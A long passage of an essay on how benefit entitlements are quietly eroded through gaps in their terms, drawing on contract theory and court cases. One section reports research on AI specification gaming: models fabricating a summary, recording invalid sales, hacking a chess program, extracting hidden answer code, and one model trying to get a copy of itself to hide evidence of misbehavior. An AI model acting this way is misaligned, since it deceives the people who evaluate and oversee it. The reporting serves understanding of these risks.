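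The second remedy is to update the score regularly. This isn't enough in the worst case, because the robot could wreck an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain before the next update, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. The method therefore assumes that the robot never wastes resources. The person names the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they use, lets the robot make small changes, and then chooses again. Each round leaves her better off until the attributes she can name matter no more than the next one on the list. The robot must change the world slowly enough for her to keep up, and it must not interfere with the updates. Combining this remedy with the first gives the best possible outcome in the model.

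### An entitlement is a limit on the allocator

The robot's only goal is to raise its score, whereas an entitlement restricts an allocator that has another goal, such as making a profit, lowering taxes or winning an election.

This is mostly worse for the holder. Ad revenue in the example more than doubled, which made up for some of the damage, but a contractor that owes 2,000 calories a day has no reason to supply 4,000. The money it saves on the driver leaves the program. The holder also gains nothing early on, because the allocator starts by cutting.

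Updating the specification also works less well. The proof that small steps help assumes that freed resources go into the named attributes, but an allocator spends them elsewhere. New floors would still help, but the model also assumes that whoever updates the goal benefits from it. A legislature that pays for an entitlement may prefer not to update its terms.

### Why the terms have gaps

OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The system earned a high score by circling the targets that gave points, without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare mistakes like this to gaps in contracts. Economists and lawyers concluded long ago that people can rarely write a complete contract, one that states what each side must do in every possible situation. Most of their reasons apply equally to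 entitlements and to the goals people give AI systems.

| Why a gap exists | In an entitlement | In an AI system's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | Treaty negotiators in the 1870s did not provide for inflation | Designers did not expect the boat to go in circles |
| Covering it costs too much | Drafting and inspecting hundreds of standards | Engineering time |
| Nobody can prove the facts to an enforcer | Whether a carer was gentle | Designers don't know how to train the system on it |
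| The parties plan to fill it later | The Crown's promise to consider raising the Robinson annuities | Designers plan to revise the goal |
| Silence benefits one side | A bidder knows which feature it will cut and doesn't mention it | A future system might hide information so that nobody changes its goal |

More careful drafting helps with the first two rows but does little for the others. Longer negotiations will not make a bidder disclose a planned cut that it wants to hide.

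Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks. Paying teachers for their pupils' test scores, for example, takes time away from creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. An employer can therefore do better by leaving a measurable task out of the contract, much as extra clauses made things worse for the home-care client.

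People manage with incomplete contracts because laws and customs supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone to carry boxes across a room where a vase, not covered by the contract, stands in the way. The worker walks around it because she knows that a court, her employer, her next employer or her own conscience would hold her responsible for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will require AI systems that can work out such implied terms from the laws and customs around them. Writing all the customs into the system would be as impossible as writing the complete contract.

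Implied terms have not always protected benefit claimants, however, because an allocator that understands the purpose of an entitlement also needs a reason to serve it. The officials in Los Angeles who turned away homeless people without birth certificates knew what emergency shelter was for. The worker in the example is careful with the vase partly because somebody will notice if it breaks.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the same analysis to chatbots. A chatbot that developers reward for helpfulness may learn to write long answers because they get higher ratings without being more useful. The paper argues that gaps in a system's goals are partly an opportunity, since they leave room for the people affected to help decide what the system should do.

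### A promise about results

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued against the usual view that a contract can't protect a holder from cuts nobody foresaw. People ultimately care about the benefit they get, so a contract can promise a benefit and leave the physical details until the time comes.

In one simple case, a seller will supply a buyer with a good worth v to her, but neither knows yet what the good will be. They agree that the seller will later offer a good, and the buyer will either accept it and pay v or refuse it and pay nothing. The seller makes money only by offering the right good, so the contract doesn't have to describe it in advance.

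For more complicated cases, the contract needs a procedure that makes people tell the truth. Simplified and applied to an entitlement, it might work like this:

1. The state owes a woman care worth $1,000 a month to her. Each year the agency proposes a package of care and declares that it is worth that much.
2. She can accept the package, or she can declare that it is worth only $600 to her. If she does, both sides pay a fine.
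3. If the agency thinks she is lying, it can pay to test her by offering $650 in cash instead of the care. Someone who values the care at $600 takes the cash. If she keeps the care, it must be worth more to her than she said, and she pays another fine.
4. If she takes the cash, the agency was wrong to test her and pays a fine that is larger than anything it could have gained.

Because the agency and the recipient can each expose the other's lies, the agency does best to propose an honest package at the start. The recipient accepts it, and neither side pays a fine. The written specification doesn't have to mention vegetables or drivers.

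Maskin and Tirole proved that, under certain assumptions, such procedures can achieve whatever a complete contract could. Both sides must be able to estimate the probabilities of their future gains and losses, and must know the facts when the time comes. A court must be able to check whether a proposed action is possible. The parties must also be able to commit not to renegotiate, or be averse to risk.

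The procedure also can't reveal facts that make no difference to anyone's benefit. In one of their examples, a worker's widgets come out blue if he works hard and red if he doesn't, and the buyer doesn't mind the color. A contract that paid only for blue widgets would make him work and protect him from bad luck. But if nobody foresaw the colors, the contract can't mention them, and the procedure won't reveal them. Similarly, nobody values an agency's records of when its carers arrived for their own sake, so a drafter has to think of them in advance.

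Maskin and Tirole wanted to show that unforeseen events alone can't explain why contracts are incomplete, and that economists need a better theory of people's limited ability to reason. They did not suggest that people use these procedures. Maskin repeats in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that failing to describe events in advance can matter when the theorem's assumptions don't hold.

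Experiments suggest that people's reasoning and emotions are the problem. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind in a laboratory in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2017). In a substantial number of cases, people did not tell the truth, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening found in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021) that people who faced large fines retaliated against those who challenged them, even when the challenge was justified. When the researchers redesigned the procedure to allow for retaliation, people told the truth at high rates.

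Retaliation would be a serious danger for someone who depends on the agency to get her out of bed. She also can't risk a large fine on an income of $1,000 a month, while the agency can pay fines out of its budget. And if the agency belongs to the government that runs the courts and collects the fines, somebody independent has to make it pay. So Maskin and Tirole refute the claim that drafters must foresee every cut, but their solution works only if the holder can risk a dispute and the enforcer is stronger than the allocator.

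### When the cuts stop

The claim that no written terms can stop erosion is also weaker in four ordinary situations.

The lowest feasible levels may be high. If the food contractor in the earlier example cooked for paying customers in the same kitchen, it might have to keep the fresh vegetables and the hot food. Its other four cuts would leave a meal worth $9.30 to the resident instead of $5.60, so the quality factor would be 0.66 instead of 0.40. Food safety laws and professional standards also raise the lowest feasible levels. But technology can lower them. A telephone helpline once needed someone to answer it, so callers always got some human attention. Software has removed that minimum, though the terms that promise a helpline have not changed.

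If an entitlement has few features, a drafter can cover all of them. A cash payment, for example, has an amount, an index, a date and some conditions for claiming it. But the index also needs its own definition, as holders of Argentina's inflation-linked bonds learned.

The allocator may care about the holders. It then weighs the money it saves against the harm it does, and it keeps a feature if

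> w × harm to the holder > saving × m

where w is the weight it gives the holder's interests compared with its own, and m is what a dollar is worth to it in its next best use. For a company that wants profit, m is 1. The contractor in the example had a w of zero and made every cut. If w were 0.6, it would still make five of the six, and only the driver's knock at the door would survive, because leaving it out saves $0.70 and costs the resident $1.40. The contractor has to value the resident's interests at more than three-quarters of its own before it keeps everything that is worth its cost.

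A third party may fill gaps in the specification, as the Supreme Court of Canada did when it held that the Crown could not honorably leave the Robinson annuity at $4. The threat of a judgment protects a feature only if the expected penalty exceeds the saving. Replacing fresh vegetables with starch saves a contractor $657 a year per resident. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that a resident complains and wins, the penalty has to exceed $13,140 to deter the contractor. An allocator that can predict who is likely to complain will cut what it provides to people who are unlikely to.

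Existing entitlements probably owe some of their protection to a fifth condition, that nobody has looked very hard for savings. The proofs assume an allocator that eventually finds the cheapest plan. A human official has limited time and may never notice that the terms don't require the driver to knock. Software that can examine every feature of a service and every holder's record is much closer to the allocator in the proofs.

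### An allocator that means well

An allocator that cares about holders as much as it cares about anyone doesn't by itself protect them, because in the formula a high m does as much damage as a low w. An allocator could give everyone's interests full weight and still have a high m, for example because it has found a vaccination program where each dollar does $3 worth of good.

| Allocator | w | m | Meal features it keeps, out of six |
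|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor that wants only profit | 0 | $1 | None |
| Contractor that cares somewhat about the resident | 0.6 | $1 | The knock at the door |
| Official who values the resident and the budget equally | 1 | $1 | All except the better protein |
| Benevolent allocator with a better use for the money | 1 | $3 | None |

The benevolent allocator ends up with the same meal as the indifferent contractor. It saves $6.20 a day on each resident, and that money does $18.60 worth of good elsewhere, more than the $8.40 the resident loses, so by its own standard it would be wrong to keep the vegetables. Making the allocator more caring doesn't help, since it already cares as much about the resident as about everyone else.

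Governments are often in this position, which is why the Supreme Court of Canada would not make the Crown put the First Nations' interests first.

Somebody who judges policies only by how much good they do could accept this result. If a dollar does three times as much good when spent on vaccinations, keeping a fixed meal service leads to more death or illness. The reply is that the resident has a claim to the meals, not merely a need for them. A man who owes his bank $1,000 and gives the money to charity may have done more good with it, but he still owes the bank. The resident may also have relied on the guarantee when she decided to stay in her own home or save less, and she can't reverse those choices by the time the allocator finds a better use for the money.

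A benevolent allocator could include this reliance in its calculation. But it would then have a reason to prefer soft revocation to an open decision, because a cut that people don't notice saves as much as an open one and does less damage to public trust.

The allocator may also predictably overestimate how much good the money would do elsewhere. Suppose it compares twenty other uses for the money, each of which really does $1 of good per dollar, and its estimates typically miss by about 50 cents in either direction. The highest of the twenty estimates will average about $1.93. An allocator that believed that estimate would make every cut except the knock at the door. It would save $5.50 a day, do $5.50 worth of good with the money and cost the resident $7.00. It could avoid the mistake by discounting its highest estimates, but it would have to know how unreliable they were.

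The allocator can still publish its estimate of the gain and ask the legislature to change the law, so that the resident at least learns what she is losing and can argue against the change.

### How often AI models game their instructions

Researchers call it specification gaming when an AI model satisfies the literal terms of a task without doing what people wanted. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested for it in eight settings, five of which had nothing to do with programming. Some resemble the work of a benefits office:

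- In customer service, the model had to send each customer a link for rating its performance. It counted as gaming if a model left the link out more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones.
- In sales, the model was short of its quarterly quota, and it counted as gaming if it reached the quota by recording an invalid sale, such as a colleague's.
- In data entry, one of the files that the model had to work on was empty, and the scoring program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model made by Anthropic, read the scoring program and invented a summary of the missing article.

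All the leading models tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4, made by xAI, did so most often, and two Claude models did so least often. These models date mainly from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models in which the second was the first with additional reasoning training that rewarded good answers. The second model gamed its instructions more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. Some of this reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to game it. The average increase was 301 percent in programming settings and 43 percent in the others, which fits the idea that models learn to game instructions where their training rewards it. Training an allocator by rewarding savings might therefore teach it to find gaps in the terms.

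Telling a model explicitly not to exploit a particular weakness made gaming much rarer but did not eliminate it. Letting the model give up on a task it couldn't complete had the same effect. An explicit prohibition is a clause in a specification, so the first result is fairly direct evidence that clauses help but that a model may still break them.

Cheating rates vary so much between tasks that no single figure would apply to an allocator. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), on cheating in tests of hacking skills, cites several earlier results. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that leading models cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on general tasks but in more than 30 percent on research engineering. OpenAI's o3 tried to hack a chess program in 88 percent of runs when it faced a stronger opponent. In another set of tests, rates ranged from zero for the newest Claude models to 13.9 percent for a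 DeepSeek model, and closing loopholes in the test environment reduced cheating by 87.7 percent. This is encouraging for people who write specifications, although a test environment is much smaller than a health service.

In June 2026, METR could not measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was because the model cheated. METR (2026) was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

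METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it left them out. It considered none of the three a robust measurement, and it thought the wording of prompts and instructions could also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

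An auditor of an AI allocator could face the same difficulty. A report that a system had cut the cost of home care by 20 percent while meeting every standard would mean little until someone had checked how it met them. One possible check is to keep some tests secret. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for programming by comparing how well a model's code does on tests the model can see and on hidden ones. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a large gap suggests that the model worked toward the visible tests. A small gap doesn't prove the code is right, because the hidden tests are also limited in number.

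METR's report also mentions incidents, disclosed by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this behavior, but warned that if later models seemed to misbehave less, they might only have become better at hiding it.

All these results concern models that broke rules or faked results to get a higher score. Such models are closer to the ambulance staff who altered response times than to the contractor who delivers 2,000 calories of starch and complies with every term. A model that never cheats could still make all six cuts to the meal. To find out, researchers would have to give it a food budget, a calorie requirement and a reward for saving money, and see what it served.

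## Designs and remedies compared

Some designs leave an allocator much less to cut than others, although all leave something. If a city owes its housebound residents meals, a contractor can meet that obligation with 2,000 calories of starch. If the city owes each of them $11 a day instead, nobody can swap their vegetables for starch.

### Cash instead of services

Paying an entitlement in cash prevents it from losing value through a decline in quality, as food or personal care can. The holder chooses the supplier and can leave a bad one.

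Needs that vary a lot between people are harder to meet this way. Suppose care for ten people costs $10,000 a month, with one person needing $7,000 and the others about $333 each. Paying each person $1,000 gives nine people three times what they need and leaves the tenth without most of his care. The allocator could pay each person according to need, but the amount would then depend on an assessment like the one that cut home care in Arkansas.

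Some people also find money for care hard to manage. Thirteen English councils tested individual budgets for social care from 2005 to 2007, and Caroline Glendinning led an evaluation that compared people chosen at random for a budget with people on ordinary services. Users of mental health services reported a better quality of life with a budget, but older people with one reported lower wellbeing, perhaps because arranging their own care was a burden.

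Food stamps are close to cash. A household that gets $300 in food stamps and would spend $400 on food anyway can treat them as money, because they free up $300 of its own. If the state bans buying soda with food stamps, that household can still buy soda with its other $100. A household with no other money for food can't buy it, so the ban affects the poorest recipients most.

In June 2026 a federal judge threw out the Department of Agriculture's approval of bans in five states on buying candy, soft drinks, energy drinks and some other products with SNAP benefits, according to Mondaq's *District Court Vacates USDA Approval Of Five State SNAP Pilot Projects*. None of the states made medical exceptions, and several plaintiffs were diabetics who use some of the banned products to manage their blood sugar. The law defines food very broadly, with exceptions for alcohol, tobacco and hot meals. The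 judge held that the department could not let states narrow that definition under a provision meant to make the program more efficient. She did not rule on whether the bans were good policy. Hardy (2026), in *Lawsuit seeks to block Missouri and Kansas restrictions on SNAP purchases*, reported that recipients brought a class action in November against restrictions in 18 states.

### Which index

A cash payment needs an index to keep its value. In a year when prices rise 8 percent and wages 2 percent, a payment linked to prices keeps its purchasing power, while one linked to wages loses 5.6 percent of it. In most years wages grow faster than prices, and people who receive a price-linked payment fall behind workers. A payment linked to output per person keeps up with the economy even if wages don't, but it shrinks in a recession.

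Governments sometimes step in when a link to national output would shrink an entitlement. Italy revalues workers' pension savings by the average growth of national output over five years. When that average turned slightly negative in 2014, the government issued a decree to stop the savings from falling. An output link that applies only when output grows costs more than its designers planned, and a later government may use the extra cost as a reason to abandon the link.

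### When the payer is also the seller

Cash protects people only if they can spend it somewhere the allocator doesn't control. Suppose that a holder spends a share z of her payment on things the allocator sells, such as housing, and that these have a weight v in the official price index. If the allocator raises their prices by a proportion m, an indexed payment keeps this much of its value:

> (1 + v × m) ÷ (1 + z × m)

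If holders spend 60 percent of the payment with the allocator (z), the allocator's prices make up 10 percent of the index (v), and the allocator raises those prices by half, the payment keeps 1.05 ÷ 1.30, or 81 percent, of its purchasing power. The allocator has followed the indexation rule exactly and still taken back almost a fifth of the payment's value. The index fails because it covers the whole country, while the allocator raises prices only for its own tenants. An index based on what holders buy would make v equal to z and remove the loss.

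That index would not help if the allocator keeps prices low and lets the goods run out. The Soviet government raised meat prices in 1962, put down a protest in Novocherkassk by shooting demonstrators, and then left state meat prices almost unchanged for decades. Measured at the official price, wages and pensions kept their value, but shoppers queued for meat that had often sold out.

Ordinary sellers can also absorb some of the money. Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran studied a Mexican program that randomly assigned villages to receive boxes of food, cash of equal value, or nothing. Trucking in food added to the local supply, and prices were lower in those villages than in the ones that got cash. The price difference was worth 11 percent of the transfer to consumers. In rural Kenya, a charity gave poor households cash worth about 15 percent of the local economy, and Dennis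 Egger and colleagues found that prices rose by only about 0.1 percent. Kenyan shops and farms could apparently sell more without charging more. Landlords in a city with no room to build can't house more tenants, so sellers probably capture more of a cash benefit for housing than of one for food.

### Alaska's share of a fund

A share of a fund needs no price index, because the payment depends on what the fund earns. Alaska has paid one since 1982. In 1976, before most of its oil money arrived, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the state may only invest. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the law on the yearly dividend, which has three steps:

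1. Add up the fund's net income for the last five years and take 21 percent of it.
2. Move half of that amount to a dividend account.
3. Divide the account by the number of eligible residents.

Together, the first two steps set aside 10.5 percent of the total income from five years, or a little over half of one average year's income. Averaging over five years keeps one bad year in the markets from eliminating the payment.

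In May 2016, Alaska's legislature appropriated an estimated $1.362 billion for Permanent Fund dividends under the statutory formula. Oil prices had collapsed and the state was in a fiscal crisis. In June, Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut the amount to $695.65 million. The legislature met in July but did not override the veto. Each eligible resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,000.

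State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The constitution generally forbids dedicating state revenue to a special purpose, but the 1976 amendment made an exception for the Permanent Fund. Under the amendment, the fund's income goes into the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law." Wielechowski argued that the dividend law provided otherwise, so the money should move automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto.

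The court unanimously disagreed. It held that the exception covered revenue going into the fund but not income coming out. The sentence about income let the legislature choose a different account, which it had done, but did not let it commit the money for future years. The court also found no evidence in the ballot language, the newspapers or the sponsor's statement that the voters of 1976 had understood the amendment as Wielechowski did. The dividend therefore has to go through the ordinary budget every year.

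Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund, which nobody can spend without an amendment, and leaves the dividend to politicians who need money for schools and roads. In 2018 the legislature began drawing a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year to help pay for public services, but it did not repeal the dividend formula. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor that year after promising to pay the full formula amount. In 2019 that would have been about $3,000 per person, but Alaskans received $1,606.

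The dividend rose from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high and the payment included energy relief, but had fallen to $1,000 by 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and prices have more than tripled since then. That payment was unusually large, but even the $386 paid in 1983 would be about $1,250 in 2025 money.

These cuts are mostly made in public. Legislators vote on the amount each year, and newspapers compare it with what the formula would give. Still, a resident who read only the statute would expect more than three times what she received in 2025.

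### Who controls the capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for sharing income once AI and robots can do nearly all work. It ranks the proposals by how much control people get over the capital that produces the income.

- A basic income gives the least. People can vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies operating in the country.
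- A public fund such as Alaska's makes the state a shareholder. It can vote on how companies are run and collect dividends even from companies that move abroad.
- Basic capital gives each person shares of their own. The dividends reach them without passing through the state.
- At the extreme, each person would own particular machines and have a device to switch them off or even destroy them.

Trammell and Ho include the last proposal to show where the principle leads, and warn that it would carry immense risks. The proposal is meant to replace the strike. Workers can stop production by staying home, a power they would lose if robots did all the work. But strikes work only when many people join, and an owner who switched off her machine would lose her own income while it was off.

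They think the fear behind such proposals may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already make large transfers to people whose work has little market value, especially the old. Taxpayers keep paying partly because other taxpayers would punish anyone who stopped, and that could continue indefinitely. They also see why people would want a stronger guarantee than the continued good conduct of the rich.

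People could use a basic income to buy shares themselves, so the state needs a reason to hand out capital instead of cash. Trammell and Ho give several. Many people would save too little or invest badly. If a few people own almost everything, they can gain political power over the rest, so each person's shares also protect her neighbors. And a large fund can buy into private companies that small investors can't reach, and can vote its shares as a block.

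Alaska's 2016 dividend was easier to cut because the money passed through the state government before it reached residents. If it had come from shares in residents' own names, Governor Walker would have needed a tax to take the money. That was possible, but it would have required a bill, and taxpayers would have seen it coming.

Personal shares have weaknesses too. The company's directors set the dividend and can keep the profits to build more data centers. Normally a shareholder could sell a few shares for income instead. But Trammell and Ho note that a scheme might restrict selling so that nobody ends up with nothing, and a holder who can't sell depends on the directors much as Alaskans depend on their legislature. Letting people sell a small percentage each year would avoid this. But new companies can still dilute the holders' share.

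Growiec and colleagues count basic capital among the designs most likely to reduce inequality permanently, along with a basic income that rises and falls with capital income and is funded by capital taxes. In their model, foreigners can also own some of a country's capital and send the profits abroad. In a country that develops little AI of its own, a large part of the profits might leave, and only the part the government can tax would support a basic income. A fund that owned foreign companies would do better there, as long as the governments of those companies' home countries kept allowing the dividends to leave.

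### Paying without a claim

An institution that already knows who qualifies can pay them without waiting for a claim. Since 2015, Austria has paid its family allowance for most newborns automatically once the hospital reports the birth, so eligible parents don't miss out by failing to complete a form.

Automatic payment works best when one official record shows who qualifies, but it misses people who aren't in that record. In 2020 the American tax authority sent pandemic payments automatically to people who had filed tax returns. People whose incomes were too low to require filing often had to register themselves, although many of them needed the money most.

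Automation can also take money back. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed unemployment benefit in the second half would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was unemployed. The government then sent her a demand for repayment, and she had to disprove the debt with old payslips. The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before the courts and public pressure ended it. Automatic payment therefore needs a rule that the allocator should have to prove an overpayment from records covering the right weeks before it stops or recovers any money.

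### Buying elsewhere

When people have a right to buy a delayed service elsewhere at the payer's expense, the payer no longer saves money by delaying it. Suppose a public hospital can do an operation for $8,000 and a private clinic charges $10,000. If a patient may go to the clinic after a month, making her wait longer costs the public system $2,000 more, so it has a good reason to treat her in time.

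Denmark has had such a right since 2002. It let patients facing a wait of more than two months for treatment go to a private hospital that had an agreement with the public system, and in 2007 the government shortened the limit to one month. After a strike in 2008 left a long backlog, the government suspended the right until mid-2009. The suspension was public, so it was not soft revocation, but it came when queues were longest.

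American parents of disabled children have a similar right. If the public school fails to offer an appropriate education, they can place the child in a private school and claim the fees back. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1985, adding that parents who act on their own do so at their own financial risk. They have to pay first and then win their case, so a family without savings can't use the right unless a private school agrees to wait for its money.

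Even if the clinic is paid directly, a right to care fails when there is no other provider or the payer sets the price too low. English patients may go to any dentist who will treat them on the NHS, but in many areas no dentist will. To work, the right needs a price that some provider will accept and a waiting-time clock that the body allocating care doesn't control.

### Independent figures and scheduled reviews

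When an entitlement's terms have gaps, someone has to correct the result afterwards, and that requires accurate figures. Argentina's government would have found it much harder to understate inflation if it had been unable to dismiss the head of the statistics office over an unwelcome number.

Even when independent statisticians measure inflation, whoever sets the payments still chooses which measure to use. Britain publishes several honest ones. In 2010 the government announced that most benefits and public pensions would follow the consumer price index instead of indexes that usually rose faster. It expected to save almost £6 billion a year by 2014–15. The choice was defensible, because statisticians had sound objections to the old retail price index, and the government openly published the expected saving. But if one index rises 2.9 percent a year and another 2 percent, after twenty years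 a payment linked to the slower one is 16 percent smaller than a payment linked to the faster one.

A scheduled review limits how long a mistake can last. If a government restores a fixed payment's full value every five years and prices rise 3 percent a year, the payment is worth about 6 percent less than its full value on average between reviews. If the government skips one review, the payment will have lost more than a quarter of its value after ten years. The law should therefore specify what happens if a review is missed. If the payment then rises automatically with prices, the people who want to cut it have to act, rather than the holders who want to keep its value.

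Reviews are most useful for quality and friction, for which no index exists. A reviewer could ask a random sample of holders how the service has changed, or have testers apply for the benefit and record how far they get. The allocator will prepare for whatever it knows the reviewer will check, so the reviewer should vary the checks.

### Germany's method test

When an entitlement's terms give no number, courts can apply a standard, such as the honor of the Crown in *Restoule* or human dignity in Germany.

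In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on Germany's basic benefit for people without work, then known as Hartz IV, which had started at €345 a month for a single adult. The court held that the constitution's principles of human dignity and the social state together create a right to a minimum that covers physical survival and some participation in social and cultural life. It did not set an amount. Judges would intervene if an amount was evidently too low, which this one was not, and otherwise they would check how the legislature had reached it. The legislature had to estimate people's needs openly and consistently from reliable data.

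In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the legislature had not properly calculated the basic subsistence benefit. Officials had started from a survey of what poor households spent, then deducted money for items such as furs, tailored clothes and gliders without checking whether poor households bought any. They left out education entirely. Children under 14 got 60 percent of the adult rate, though nobody had studied what children need, such as schoolbooks. The yearly increase followed the value of public pensions, which has nothing to do with the cost of subsistence. The court gave the legislature until the end of the year to redo the calculation.

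The new calculation raised the adult benefit by €5 a month, from €359 to €364. Lawmakers also based it on a poorer group of single households than before and excluded spending on alcohol and tobacco. In 2014 the court ruled that the benefit was still constitutional. A test of method forces the allocator to show its reasoning, but a careful allocator can still justify nearly the same amount.

The court went further in 2012, when it ruled on benefits for asylum seekers. A single adult received about €225 a month, an amount unchanged since 1993 although prices had risen by more than 30 percent. The law required the government to adjust the amount each year if necessary. The court found the benefit evidently insufficient and set a transitional rate itself, about €346 a month for 2012. It held that the aim of discouraging migration could not justify paying less than human dignity requires.

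The second case was easier to judge because the loss came from rising prices, which are measurable, and Germany already had a calculated minimum to compare the benefit with. A court would find it harder to rule that a benefit had become evidently insufficient because caseworkers were less patient with claimants.

### Missouri's telephone line

American law requires states to give food stamp applicants "timely, accurate, and fair service". In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), Judge Douglas Harpool of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri had to decide whether a telephone line met that standard.

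Applicants in Missouri had to complete an interview within 30 days, and most did it by phone. In July 2023 the average caller waited more than fifty minutes, and the system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line. For much of that year it started turning callers away by 2 p.m., four hours before the line officially closed. After 30 days without an interview, software refused the application, even if the person had tried to call. More than half of all refusals that July were for missed interviews.

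Mary Holmes, who had throat cancer and no internet access, paid a relative to drive her to an office, where staff refused to interview her. On one call she heard that 472 people were ahead of her, waited two hours and never reached anybody. The state denied her application and approved her only after she sued.

The federal government pays the entire cost of food stamps and at least half the cost of running the program. Missouri therefore saved only its share of the salaries of the staff who would have answered the phone. Harpool ruled that the state had broken the food stamp law, denied applicants due process and discriminated against disabled people.

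Judge Harpool of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri asked both sides for proposals and ordered monthly reports, but after a year the reports showed no progress. In March 2025 the average wait on the interview line was still almost fifty minutes, and the longest was over six hours. In *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), he replaced the general standard with numerical limits. Nine in ten callers had to get through within 20 minutes, and no more than 20 percent of applications could fail for lack of an interview.

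Numerical limits bring back the problems of a written specification. A state could shorten the average wait by turning away more callers before they join the queue. Harpool anticipated part of this problem and forbade the state to refuse anyone whom the system had turned away more than once. The 20 percent limit was less clear, because he had described the existing rate of about half sometimes as a share of refusals and sometimes as a share of applications. If a state refuses 40 of every 100 applications, and half of those refusals are for missed interviews, it rejects 20 percent of applications for that reason and already complies if the limit is a share of applications.

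The numbers lasted fifteen months, until the Eighth Circuit canceled the order in August 2026. In *Holmes v. Bax* (2026), the court upheld part of the 2024 ruling, reversed part and sent the case back. It also removed Empower Missouri, a nonprofit, from the case, because spending money to oppose the state's practices did not count as an injury. Holmes could still pursue her due process claim, but the state was under no order four and a half years after she sued.

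From October 1, Missouri also required SNAP applicants to document their housing, child care and financial resources (KBIA, *Missouri SNAP recipients to face new verification requirements Oct. 1*, 2026). *As holidays approach, more Missourians are applying for SNAP* (Cunningham, 2026) reported that by late November more people were applying and fewer were getting approved. Advocates suspect the paperwork is the reason for the drop in approvals. More people who don't qualify may also be applying, and the approval figures alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

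### Who can go to court

Alaska's food stamp applicants already had a legal deadline, since federal law gives states between seven and 30 days to decide. Ten applicants sued in 2023 over months-long waits, and in 2024 Judge Sharon Gleason ordered the state to meet the deadlines. When she ended the case in May 2026, the state was handling 29 percent of applications on time and taking 47 days on average, according to KYUK's *Federal judge sides with state in Alaskans’ lawsuit over SNAP delays* (2026).

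Gleason had to follow the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*. As the Tenth Circuit summarized that decision in *Lancaster v. Cartmell*, a law under which Congress gives money to the states creates rights that individuals can enforce only if it does so in clear, unambiguous terms. Gleason found that the food stamp law does not meet that standard. The applicants plan to appeal and can continue in state court with a claim under Alaska's constitution.

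People can still challenge a federal agency that changes the rules without authority, as the food stamp recipients did over soda. In October 2026 Judge Richard Stearns blocked the stricter illness test that the federal Medicaid agency had added to the exemption from work requirements. Legal aid lawyers estimated that the test put close to 140,000 people in Missouri at risk, according to KCUR's *Missourians exempt from Medicaid work rules get a reprieve* (2026). Stearns left in place a requirement that states reject a diagnosis more than a year old.

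In American federal courts, an added condition is now easier to challenge than a slow queue, because a judge can compare an agency's written rule with the law. When a state hires too few people to answer the phone, the only evidence is statistical, and in Alaska the reports that supplied the statistics ended with the case. A legislature that wants enforceable deadlines should state in the law that applicants may sue over them.

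### The case against rigid guarantees

The drafters of Alaska's constitution called dedicated revenue "a fiscal evil" because it takes spending decisions away from the legislature and the governor. If past legislatures have already committed all the money, voters can't change much by electing a new legislature.

Rigid guarantees also move losses onto everyone else. Suppose a government's revenue falls from 100 to 90. If it has guaranteed 40 of its spending, the other 60 has to fall by 17 percent. If it has guaranteed 70, the remaining 30 has to fall by a third. Guarantees tend to go to people who were organized when the rules were written, and they aren't necessarily the neediest.

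Illinois's constitution forbids reducing public employees' pensions. Many of its retirees get a fixed 3 percent increase each year, which exceeded inflation for most of the 2010s. The state passed a law to reduce these increases, but its Supreme Court struck it down in 2015. The legislature had already given employees hired from 2011 onward much smaller pensions, so the savings came from newer workers instead of older ones.

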